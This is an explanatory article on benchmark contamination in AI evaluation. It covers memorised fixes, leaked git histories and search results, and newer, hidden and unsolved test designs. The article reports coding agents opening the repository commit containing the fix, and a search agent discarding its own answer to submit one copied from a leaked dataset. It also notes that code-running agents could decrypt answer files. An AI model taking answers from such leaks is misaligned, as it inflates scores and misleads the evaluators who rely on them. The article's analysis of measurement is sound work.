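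OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks each model could recall, so these examples do not show how much recall raised any model's score. The 31 nearly impossible tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, which gives a rough idea of the size of the effect for GPT-5.2. But recall could also have helped on ordinary tasks, and the model may have solved some of the 31 by guessing well.

*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) provides separate evidence. Models were about six times better at identifying the files a fix changed on this benchmark than on others, even with so little information that the task should have been impossible. Some of this advantage may come from familiarity with Django and other well-known projects, which a model could have without having seen the fixes.

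Recall helps most on the tasks with overly strict tests. A model has little reason to name its function `get_annotation` unless it has seen the fix, but one that remembers the fix will pass. If the 82 faulty tasks were truly impossible without such knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most 83.6%. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi et al., 2026) reports 96.6% for Claude Opus 5.0, so the model passed at least 65 of the 82 in an average run. Recall is an obvious possible explanation, though the model may also be good at guessing how a project's developers name things, or some of the tasks may be easier than the auditors thought. A difference of a few points between two models at this level is therefore very weak evidence of which is better at fixing bugs.

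### Fixes left in the repository's history

Besides recalling a fix from training, agents have been able to look it up during the test. Projects keep their code in Git, a program that saves each recorded change as a commit. To set up a task, an evaluator returns the code to its state before the fix. The later commits stay on the disk unless the evaluator deletes them, and an agent can display them with a single command. The SWE-bench team had written code to hide this later history, but learned in 2025 that it did not remove everything, and patched it.

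*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes one such run, on a bug in a package that removes malicious code from web pages. The bug report suggested that an old problem had returned. Before editing any code, the agent searched the project's history for the old issue's number and opened the commit that had fixed the problem. A human programmer might well have done the same, so an agent can contaminate its own test by following ordinary good practice.

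Gupta and colleagues measured the effect on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks built in a similar way. They ran each model five times in the official containers (the tasks' packaged environments), then compared the results with runs in containers where they had removed the later history. They switched off internet access in both cases. The table shows the percentage of tasks that some of the models solved.

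| Model | Later history available | Later history removed | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75 | 43.39 | −14.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45 | 50.58 | −6.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67 | 50.01 | −3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90 | 56.58 | −3.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.58 | 53.70 | −0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00 | 54.50 | +0.50 |

Of the 13 commercial models compared, only the two Claude 4.6 models and GPT-5.4 had scores that changed by much more than a point. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from third to eighth in the ranking, behind the older Opus 4.5. The result for Qwen3-Coder Next is close to the 44.3% its developer had published, which suggests that the developer's test did not have the leak, or that the model did not use it there.

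The effect depends on what an agent does with the history. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that an auditor has to establish separately that the answer was within reach, that the agent used it, and that this raised the score. GPT-5.4 opened the exact commit containing the fix and then solved the task in 5.33% of cases. Its score was only 3.32 points lower without the later history, so it could probably have solved some of those tasks anyway. Opus 4.6 opened the exact commit in 4.67% of cases but lost more than 4.67 points without the later history. The count of exact commits opened leaves out other ways to find the answer, such as a later commit that contains the same code.

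Gupta and colleagues also told four Qwen models to search the history before editing any file. Qwen3.6 27B then solved 66.8% of the tasks, compared with 51.4% under the usual instructions and 49.7% with the later history removed. A little of that gain may come from older commits, which are legitimate to read. Even so, a small change to the prompt can make a model gain 15 points or more from a leak it otherwise hardly uses.

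SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages, had the same leak. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the code for preparing its containers had removed later history from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. Agents could find the fix by searching that history for the pull request numbers given in the task descriptions. After the researchers removed the later history, none of the eight models they tested scored higher on the 300 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell the most, by 8.0 points.

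Evaluators can delete only the later commits, as Gupta and colleagues did, or the whole history. Cursor, which makes a code editor, deletes the whole history and also blocks network access, except for downloads of software packages. Deleting it all is safer but takes away a tool that programmers use. Blocking the network is necessary in either case, because the same fix is on GitHub. Angulo and colleagues do not count telling the agent not to look for answers as a control, because that relies on the agent's obedience.

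### Answers found through web search

A search agent needs the web to do its job, so evaluators cannot disconnect it. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity on three question sets: Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 difficult expert-written questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA. They recorded every web page the agents retrieved and looked for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

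| Benchmark | Share of questions where the agent retrieved a copy |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA | 1.0–1.2% |
| GPQA | 1.9–4.2% |

In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in the dataset and submitted that instead. The official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA require an access request, but other users had uploaded open copies. Some of these users had removed the canary string, distinctive text that benchmark makers include so that developers can filter the test out of their training data.

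Agents did better on the affected questions from Humanity's Last Exam than on the others, but the affected questions could have been easier. To check, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran them, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the overall score is about half a point (3.4% of questions × 15 points). This is much smaller than the effect of leaked repository histories on the most affected coding models.

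The true effect of web search could be larger, because the check only flagged web addresses that contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. It missed papers, blogs and copies under other names. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) defines contamination more broadly, to include pages that reveal the question's context without its answer and search results that only identify the benchmark. But the problem varies between products. Han and colleagues found that search agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

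Han and colleagues also restricted the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, so later pages had probably been helping, whether or not they contained the answers. But date filters are unreliable. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested them in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Despite the filter, at least one retrieved page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. A model's Brier score, a measure of forecasting error where lower is better, was 0.10 with the leaky pages and 0.24 with clean ones. Always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions gives a score of 0.25, which is hardly worse than the model's score with clean pages.

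### The replacements

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. When it questioned models about the new tasks, it found fewer and milder signs of recall, and no model could write out a complete fix from memory. But the tasks came from the history of existing projects, and their official containers had the history leak that Gupta and colleagues measured.

They also had many faulty tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed them and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken. In a separate review, software engineers judged 249 broken. Many had overly strict tests or left out requirements, as in SWE-bench Verified. The engineers also judged that the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark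 was tests that let incomplete solutions pass. By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark and did not name a replacement.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro in June because some models were copying fixes from the commit history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. It switched to Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark, which reordered its index of coding agents. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Copying may not explain the whole change. Differences in setup probably mattered too, since Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's tests, while Gupta and colleagues measured 59.4% for the same model with their own harness.

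DeepSWE has 113 tasks that require larger code changes, and GPT-6 Astra solved 77.7% of them in Gupta and colleagues' tests. They did not repeat their history comparison on DeepSWE, and OpenAI's audit did not cover it, so it is unclear how far DeepSWE avoids the older benchmarks' problems.

Another approach is to keep collecting new tasks from GitHub automatically, as *SWE-rebench* (2025) does. A model can't recall the fix for a task newer than its training cut-off, but the fix is still public by the time of the test, so evaluators have to block network access and clean the repository's history. The project's own tests may also match the issue as poorly as those in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. The SWE-bench team has moved further from its original design with ProgramBench, released in May 2026, in which models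 have to build whole programs from scratch.

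## Fixed-answer tests with new, hidden or unsolved questions

A test with fixed answers can still resist contamination if models have not been exposed to its questions. Evaluators can write new questions, replace old ones on a schedule, generate them with a program or keep them secret. They can also ask questions that nobody has answered yet.

### GSM1k, a fresh copy of GSM8K

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models solved more than 95% of its test questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, to find out how much of that success was memorization. People wrote the new problems without help from language models.

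A lower score on new problems is weak evidence of contamination if the new problems are harder, so the team spent most of its effort matching the new set to GSM8K in difficulty. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one that took that many. A second person then solved it without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the reviews. The team dropped another 170 so that the answers in both sets were of similar size.

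They then checked whether the GSM1k problems matched those in GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Others solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 from GSM8K, so GSM1k may be slightly easier.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on it, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models did about as well on both sets. With roughly 1,200 questions in a set, a gap of two or three points can arise by chance, so a pattern across a family of models is better evidence than any single result. Even the affected models had learned some mathematics, since Phi-2 scored 6 points lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

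Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why the strongest models' scores did not drop. The developers may have cleaned the training data more carefully, or the models may be able to solve such problems whether or not the problems were in their training data. The researchers favour the second explanation, because the score of Mistral's largest model did not drop and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone.

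But comparing scores on GSM8K and GSM1k could also miss a leak's effect. If people can hardly tell the two sets apart, training on GSM8K should raise scores on both. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of the MuSR murder mysteries, it improved about as much on the other half, so a similar comparison would have shown almost no sign of the training. The gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores therefore measures how much a model gains from remembering particular questions, and the total effect of the leak may be larger.

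A drop in score on new questions doesn't prove that the old ones leaked, either. Models that gave higher probabilities to the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, but the correlation was only 0.36, and one of the models with the largest drops gave the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained on similar data, or picked which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score.

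Later work has not settled how large the effect was. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* cites a drop of up to 13% for Mistral models, but Zhang and colleagues' paper reports a maximum of 8%. There is now better evidence that GSM8K is in some models' training data, since ERNIE-5.5 could recite most of it. However, ERNIE also solved most of the problems it did not recite, which fits the view that a strong model can have seen the test and still be able to do the mathematics.

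### LiveBench and the problem of changing editions

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that keeps changing, because a test that is rewritten only once does not stay new. It began with 18 kinds of task in six categories, including mathematics, coding and language. Many questions use recent material. In one task, a program adds spelling mistakes to the summary of a new scientific paper and the model has to correct them. In another, a program shuffles the sentences of a new film's plot and the model has to put them back in order.

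White and colleagues replace about a sixth of the questions in each update, so the whole test should change completely roughly every six months. They replace the oldest and easiest tasks first and keep new questions private for a month.

Recent questions protect against contamination only if they are newer than the model's training cut-off. Some of LiveBench's material was older than the test itself. One of its coding tasks gives the model part of a solution that was already on GitHub and asks for the rest, so a model could have trained on the complete solution.

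The updates also make scores from different editions hard to compare. Because they remove the easiest tasks first, a model's score can fall even if the model has not changed. After the first two updates, the average score of the models tested on every edition was about 1.2% lower. This could mean the new questions were harder, some models had memorised the old ones, or both.

LiveBench's content also changes between editions. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) counts seven categories in a recent one. The overall score is the average of the category scores, so a model that averages 60 on six categories would fall to 55.7 if a seventh were added and it scored 30 there.

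White and colleagues report that the ranking of models barely changed between editions, with a correlation above 0.997. But the first update added only 90 questions to the existing 910, and the second replaced 132 out of 1,000. Rankings based on mostly the same questions will agree, so the correlation is weak evidence about editions a year or two apart.

The solution is to run all the models on the same edition. LiveBench does this for the 40 to 50 best or most popular models, which makes its current ranking fair. But it is hard to use LiveBench to measure how much models have improved since 2024, because older models drop off the list and their scores come from a different edition.

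### BeyondBench and generated questions

A program can produce new questions much faster than people can. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) uses 44 types of task, from adding lists of numbers to solving Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. For each test, the program picks random settings, creates a problem and works out every valid answer, so a model gets credit for any of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56% on the hardest group of tasks.

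Srivastava and colleagues argue that contamination is negligible because each type of task has more than 10^15 possible problems. If a training set contained 10^12 of them, the chance that it included a particular test problem would be:

10^12 / 10^15 = 1 in 1,000

This assumes that the problems are spread evenly over a very large number of distinct possibilities, which isn't true of every task. In the N-Queens puzzle, the model has to place queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. The boards range from 4×4 to 12×12, so there are only nine different puzzles unless the program adds starting constraints.

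A bigger limitation is that the same method solves every problem of a given type. Changing the number of disks or the names of the pegs gives a new Tower of Hanoi problem, but a model that has learned the well-known procedure can solve it. Developers can also run the public generator and train on as many examples as they like. Zhang and colleagues similarly criticize tests that only change the numbers in a question, because the variations cover a tiny part of the subject.

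Srivastava and colleagues accept that their method only prevents models from memorising exact problems. They count learning a general method as real learning, which is reasonable if the claim is that a model can solve these 44 types of problem. The argument is much weaker if the score is meant to measure reasoning in general, because practice on the same templates would then be distributional contamination.

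### Hidden questions

Keeping the questions secret prevents developers from training on them by accident, but it requires trusting the test's makers to write good questions, guard the files and treat all developers equally. It also requires trusting the developers, who receive the questions during testing. Zhang and colleagues sent GSM1k to several companies, assuming the companies would not train on it. As a precaution, they held back a few problems that were not in the test. If a model later did much better on GSM1k than on those problems, that would suggest a leak, although so few problems can reveal only a large one.

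Repeated testing also leaks information, even when nobody sees the questions. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and tests them all on the same hidden set. Some versions will be lucky, and the expected score of the best one is approximately:

best score ≈ p + 1.87 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the true accuracy, n is the number of questions, and 1.87 is the average number of standard errors by which the best of 20 independent results exceeds the mean. The best version scores about 62.9% with 1,000 questions and about 66.5% with 200. The effect would usually be smaller in practice, because versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

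Hidden answers leak faster if people can submit answers directly. Somebody who changes one multiple-choice answer and resubmits can tell from the total score whether the new answer is right. Test makers can limit the number of submissions, round the scores or keep a final set of questions that each model is tested on only once.

Secrecy also keeps outsiders from looking for mistakes. OpenAI could find faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro because the tasks were public. If they had been secret, other researchers would have had to accept the scores or ignore them.

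One compromise is to publish the questions after the test. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95% on it. First Proof (2026) publishes its questions sooner. It tested five AI systems on ten research mathematics problems from October 2 to 5, 2026, and 30 experts graded the solutions. On October 14 it published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the logs. A leak during the test matters little when the questions become public within two weeks and the next batch uses new ones.

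The best system solved nine of First Proof's ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. Both results were two problems higher than in the previous batch, but each problem is worth ten points and the batches may differ in difficulty. LiveBench has the same limitation, though First Proof has far fewer questions.

Makers of public tests can also put a canary string, usually a unique random code, in every file. A model that can recite the code has almost certainly trained on a document containing it. Developers can use the code to filter documents out of their training data, but they have to choose to do so, and the filter misses copies without the code, such as some of those on Hugging Face.

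Encryption is a slightly stronger precaution. The makers publish an encrypted file along with the key, so web crawlers collect meaningless characters while evaluators can still read the questions. This fails as soon as somebody posts a decrypted copy. It also protects poorly against agents that can run code, because they can decrypt the answers during the test if they find the file and the key.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

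If nobody has solved a problem, there is no solution to leak. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* began in January 2026 with 14 problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, and grew to 50 in July. Each has a verifier, a program that checks a proposed solution.

This only works for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One such problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows and columns filled with 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A computer can check a grid almost instantly, but there are too many possible grids to try them all.

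A solution to one of these problems either meets a fixed requirement or doesn't, whereas in optimisation tasks a program can rank imperfect solutions. The problems also leave out much of mathematics. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *About FrontierMath* Q&A that the set favours problems that ask for a specific object or algorithm, and that AI may be especially good at those. Epoch also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that its verifiers could accept, so a perfect score is probably impossible.

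AI had solved three of the problems by the end of July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In August, Epoch AI provisionally added the Hadamard matrix problem to the solved list after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution and credited three people and Claude.

It is not always clear whether humans or AI solved a problem. When a team of mathematicians used AI to find a polynomial with a particular symmetry, one of them said it would be practically impossible to separate the human and AI contributions. Epoch first credited the humans. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was essential but did not work alone, and changed the status of several problems.

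Epoch retires a problem once somebody has solved it, because its test gives models a web search tool and a later model could look up the published solution. A later model is therefore not tested on the problems that an earlier one solved, so the set cannot rank the two, and Epoch does not give models percentage scores on it. A solution still shows that AI can solve a problem of a certain importance.

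An unsolved problem can still be partly contaminated. The main idea may already be in a paper that the specialists missed, and Epoch warns that a solution based on such a paper would be less impressive. Quanta Magazine reports that a website of Paul Erdős's problems listed some as open that mathematicians had solved years earlier. Drawing on such a solution would be derivative contamination, although finding a forgotten result and seeing how to use it is also a useful skill.

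The verifiers can also be wrong, and Epoch removed two problems in July because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Epoch sells access to the verifiers, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far. A buyer can try many solutions privately, but this leaks much less than repeated attempts at an ordinary test, because a solution that passes a sound verifier is a real discovery. Buyers must also tell Epoch when they succeed.

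### Keeping a score when the answers come out

Epoch has also tried to turn unsolved problems into a test for comparing models. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 of Erdős's problems that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the four other models solved none.

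These models work without internet access and have an offline library of mathematics papers dated up to 2022. That stops them from looking up new solutions, but future models may learn them in training. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) proposes to leave out any problem solved before a model's training cut-off and to compare all models on the rest.

This keeps the comparison free of contamination but removes most of the information from it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the problems as solved by people or AI systems by October 29. A model trained on data up to that date would have to be judged on the other 51. Since nobody had solved any of those, GPT-6 Astra and every earlier model would score zero. The new model could show that it was better by solving one, but the older models would all be tied. Failures on the solved problems would still be useful,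 as Epoch points out, because a model that can't solve a problem an earlier model solved is probably worse at mathematics, or at least at that kind of problem.

### Publishing questions that models cannot train on

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* proposes that researchers publish test questions as numbers that a model can use to produce an answer but cannot learn from.

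When a language model processes a question, each layer calculates two lists of numbers for every token, called keys and values, which the model stores and uses as it writes the answer. Under the proposal, the test's makers would run each question through a widely used "anchor" model and publish the stored lists, along with the last token's state just before the final layer. They would publish the correct answers as ordinary text. A model could use the stored lists and that state to start writing an answer without receiving the question's words. Ordinary training needs the words, because a model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it.

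The released numbers would have to meet three conditions. Recovering the question from them must be too difficult or expensive to be worthwhile, a model must give about the same answers from the numbers as from the text, and evaluators must be able to convert the numbers for use in other models. For the conversion, the paper suggests a mapping calculated from the two models' weights. The files would be large but manageable, at about 3.7 gigabytes for MMLU after compression.

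The plan fails if somebody can recover the questions. In their conference poster for *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, the researchers acknowledge that such attacks exist but argue that these mainly work on an older model design. They suggest adding noise, scrambling the numbers or keeping the anchor model's weights private.

An easier attack may be to add an instruction to repeat the question word for word, since the numbers put the anchor model in the same position as if it had just read the question. Enough noise might prevent this, but it could also remove details that a model needs to answer correctly. Keeping the weights private would help, but then outsiders could not calculate the mapping to their own models. The poster's alternative is a service that encodes the questions for each model, which would again require trusting a third party.

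Publishing the answers creates another weakness. A developer could load a question's numbers, keep them fixed and train the model to write the correct answer after them. The model could then memorise which answer goes with which numbers without seeing the question's words.

A model might also score badly because the conversion between models was poor. Companies that sell access to closed models usually accept text rather than stored keys and values, so outsiders would need the companies' help to run the test on those models. The poster also says the format would need changes for tasks with many steps, such as those in which an agent uses tools, because the model receives new information as it works.

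## ALE-Bench and FrontierCS: programming problems with no known best solution

AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs programming contests in which about 1,000 people at a time try to write the best program for a problem that nobody can solve exactly. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) turns 40 of these past contests into a benchmark. The researchers work at AtCoder or Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, so they had the original scoring programs and the human contestants' final rankings. FrontierCS has 240 problems in its 2026 version and compares each solution with one expert's instead of with those of many contestants.

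Neither benchmark has an answer key, but good programs for many of the problems are public, so a model could have learned one in training.

### From a delivery problem to a rank

One of the contests is about food delivery. A courier's office is at the centre of a square city, 800 units on each side, and 1,000 customers have ordered food from restaurants around the city. The courier has to choose 50 of the orders and plan as short a route as possible, starting and ending at the office and collecting each meal before delivering it. No program can check every option, because there are about 10^85 ways to choose the 50 orders, even before deciding the sequence of the 100 stops.

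Contestants submit a program that has to read any list of 1,000 orders and print a route within two seconds. Many good programs for such problems use simulated annealing, which starts with a rough solution and makes small random changes to it, such as replacing one order with another. The program keeps changes that shorten the route. Early on, it also keeps some that lengthen it, because otherwise it can get stuck at a mediocre route that no single small change improves.

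In the main experiment, Imajuku and colleagues gave each model the problem statement and four hours. The model wrote a program, and the benchmark's software ran it on 50 practice cases and returned the scores. The model then revised its program and tried again, in some cases more than 100 times. At the end, the version with the best practice score went through a single hidden test, using the same 100 cases that had decided the original contest. Each case earns:

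score = 100,000,000 / (1,000 + route length)

A route of 5,000 units scores 16,667 points, and a route of 4,500 scores 18,182. The scorer adds up the points from all 100 cases but gives the program zero if it fails any of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got almost no credit in two other contests because its programs ran very close to the time limit and sometimes exceeded it.

The software then finds the rank that the total would have earned in the original contest and converts that rank into a number called performance. Performance runs from about 0 to 3,500 and, much like a chess rating, puts results from different contests on one scale. The table shows each model's performance on the delivery problem and its average over all 40 contests.

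| Model | Food delivery | Average of 40 contests | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (high effort) | 2,472 | 1,520 | $7.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,456 | 1,352 | $11.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2,440 | 1,220 | $1.14 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1,322 | 1,217 | $2.14 |

Three models from three companies finished within 32 points of each other on the delivery problem, all far above their averages. They may have found the same good approach themselves, or learned it from published solutions, since this was one of the oldest contests in the set. They probably did not reproduce the winning program. A performance of 2,880 earned only fifth place in another contest, so these programs were probably well short of the winner's.

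The comparison with human contestants is close but not exact. Contestants could submit repeatedly, see their scores on the real test cases and watch their rivals' scores, while a model got one hidden test. But the models could use newer software libraries and slightly faster computers than contestants had in the early contests.

### Results over 40 contests

o4-mini performed above the human average of 1,260, in about the top 22% of contestants. Revision raised scores considerably. When Imajuku and colleagues accepted the first program that ran correctly, o4-mini scored 841 and only OpenAI's o3 averaged more than 1,000.

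The models were much less consistent than people. AtCoder also gives each contestant an overall rating, which rewards high results and barely penalises poor ones, and o4-mini's rating put it in the top 11.8%. But it reached a performance of 1,600 in only 32.5% of contests, while people with similar ratings did so in 56.2%. Imajuku and colleagues therefore recommend comparing AI systems by average performance. All six of o4-mini's results above 2,000 came from short contests that suited simulated annealing.

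o4-mini also averaged 1,677 in the short contests, which lasted about four hours, and 1,307 in the long ones. Imajuku and colleagues suggest that AI has more trouble matching the sophisticated solutions people devise over a longer period. That may be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it, because the people had between 8 and 15 days in the long contests and the models had four hours.

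More spending raised scores considerably. The researchers built ALE-Agent, which gives a model advice about standard techniques and develops up to 30 variations of a promising program at a time. On a harder subset of ten problems, the full agent averaged 1,879 and cost about $100 per problem. A basic version with the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 1,167 for under $8. These are single runs, so luck could explain part of the difference on any one problem, but an average gap of about 700 points is large.

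Later scores may use different limits. Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2025), updated in March 2026, includes a setting with 15 sampling iterations, and its results aren't directly comparable with those from a four-hour run.

### How good was the contamination check?

Imajuku and colleagues looked for contamination by plotting each model's performance against contest date. If a model had learned from published solutions, it should have done better on contests held before its training cut-off than on later ones. They found no notable change at the cut-off for any model.

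This is decent evidence against a very large effect, but the method could easily miss a moderate one. o4-mini's performance varied a lot between contests, with a standard deviation of about 410 points. If 30 of the contests came before the cut-off and 10 after it, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be:

410 × √(1/30 + 1/10) ≈ 150 points

A drop of up to about 300 points could therefore be mistaken for chance. That is as large as the difference between o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini, the best and worst of the four models. However, the published results point away from contamination, because o4-mini averaged higher on the ten most recent contests (1,639) than on the 30 before them (1,480). Part of this increase is probably because more of the recent contests were short.

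A contest organiser who was also one of the researchers read all 12 AI-written programs with a performance of at least 2,000. None resembled a human contestant's program closely enough to suggest copying. The models are therefore unlikely to have reproduced whole programs, but this check can't rule out that they reused a winning method from their training data. If a write-up explains that annealing with a particular kind of change wins the delivery contest, a model can implement that idea in code that looks original.

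### ALE-Agent in live contests

Live contests avoid much of this uncertainty because the problems are new and nobody has published solutions. Sakana AI has entered ALE-Agent in several of these contests with AtCoder's permission.

An early version of the agent competed live in contest 46, in spring 2025, and came 154th with a performance of 1,915. The full agent scored 2,153 on the same problem in ALE-Bench. Contamination is unlikely to explain the higher score, because the contest was newer than the Gemini model that the agent used. A simpler explanation is that the early version lacked the full agent's advice about standard techniques.

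In May 2025 the agent came 21st among more than 1,000 people in contest 47, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. Sakana AI reported that in December the agent won contest 58 against 804 people. By then it was using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which it called 4,773 times in four hours. This cost about $1,300, or 13 times the cost per problem in the earlier experiment. The improvement since May reflects some mixture of better models, a better agent and possibly more spending, but we can't tell from these results how much each contributed.

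The winning program was for a problem about investing in machines that make apples, and in machines that make those machines. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected contestants to choose a broad plan first and then refine the details by simulated annealing. ALE-Agent's program also used annealing, but it could rebuild large parts of the plan at once, and it assigned a value to machines that were not yet running. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests and is a co-author of *ALE-Bench*, said the agent's earlier solutions had stayed within the range that problem writers expected. Nochide credited the huge number of attempts, and thought people still reasoned better about part of the problem.

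This is good evidence that the agent can solve a new problem without having seen its solution, though not that it invented its methods, since simulated annealing is a standard textbook technique and the developers had given the agent advice about it. Most human contestants rely on the same techniques, so comparing the agent with them seems fair.

One win is weak evidence of consistency. Over all its contests, ALE-Agent had a calculated rating of 2,592, equivalent to 66th place among active users. Imajuku and colleagues warn that ratings reward occasional high results, so even this rating may overstate how well the agent usually performs.

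Live contests also make a poor permanent benchmark, because their solutions become public afterwards and the next model can't enter the same contest under the same conditions. If many contestants use AI, a rank among them no longer compares a model with unaided people. According to AtCoder's *Survey on Participation Divisions for Long-Term AHCs* (2026), the AI in some subscriptions can now devise, test and improve a solution for hours from the problem statement alone. AtCoder is considering separate divisions for people with and without AI in its long contests. ALE-Bench's rankings are fixed, since they all come from contests held by April 2025.

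### How FrontierCS turns a solution into a score

Mang and colleagues had no human contest results for their adapted problems, so they set a score from 0 to 100 for each one using a simple baseline program and an expert's reference solution.

In Treasure Packing, for example, a program has to fill a bag with valuable items without exceeding limits on weight and volume. The baseline program is greedy, meaning it always takes whatever looks best at that moment. The reference is an improved version of a contest champion's program. A program's score is the percentage of the gap between the baseline and the reference that it closes, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100. GPT-5 wrote a program that scored 74.

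The rules differ between problems. In World Map, adapted from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a program has to draw a square map on which certain pairs of countries share a border and no other pairs do. The score depends on R, the width of the map divided by the number of countries, and the reference has an R of 1.5:

score = 100 × (6 − R) / (6 − 1.5)

In an example with five countries, GPT-5's map was 15 squares wide, which gives an R of 3 and a score of 67. A human expert's map was 7 squares wide, which gives an R of 1.4 and a score of 102, capped at 100.

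That cut-off removes one of the main advantages of an open-ended task. Better solutions may always exist, but a model that has matched the reference earns no extra points for finding them. Square Packing, in which a program fits unit squares into the smallest possible larger square, partly avoids this by giving 95 points for matching the best known human result and up to 5 more for beating it. But the formula also gives 95 to a packing that closes only 91% of the gap, so a score of 95 doesn't show whether a model tied the human record or fell somewhat short.

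When models improve, Mang and colleagues can tighten the limits, use harder test cases or adopt a better reference without changing the problem statement. They say this keeps versions comparable, but that is true only if someone retests the old solutions. For example, if the baseline is 100 and the reference is 150, a program that reaches 130 scores 60. If the reference rises to 180, the same program scores 37.5.

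In December 2025, when FrontierCS had 156 problems, human experts averaged 95.4 on the 107 adapted from programming contests. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 29.4, and the others scored between 6 and 15. The models had to answer in one attempt without running any code, which made the test much harder than ALE-Bench, where they had four hours to revise. Gemini's average rose to 52.1 when Mang and colleagues counted the best of five attempts. UK Government BEIS's *Frontier-CS*, a separate version with 238 of the problems, tests models as coding agents, so its scores measure something different.

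Small changes to a prompt's wording can matter as much as the choice of model. In the block-packing problem, GPT-5 produced invalid programs in about 30% of attempts. After Mang and colleagues added one sentence telling it to keep track of the grid in a two-dimensional array, that fell to about 10%, and nearly 80% of attempts scored between 80 and 85. A model that remembered the same idea from a published solution would presumably improve just as much, without any copied code to reveal the source.

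### Averages and Elo ratings can disagree

Because scores on different problems are not on the same scale, an average of them is hard to interpret. This is probably why the leaderboard in Frontier-CS's *Frontier CS*, the project's own documentation, also lists Elo ratings. An Elo rating depends on how often one model beats another. The project calculates the ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which on the usual scale assumes that:

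chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

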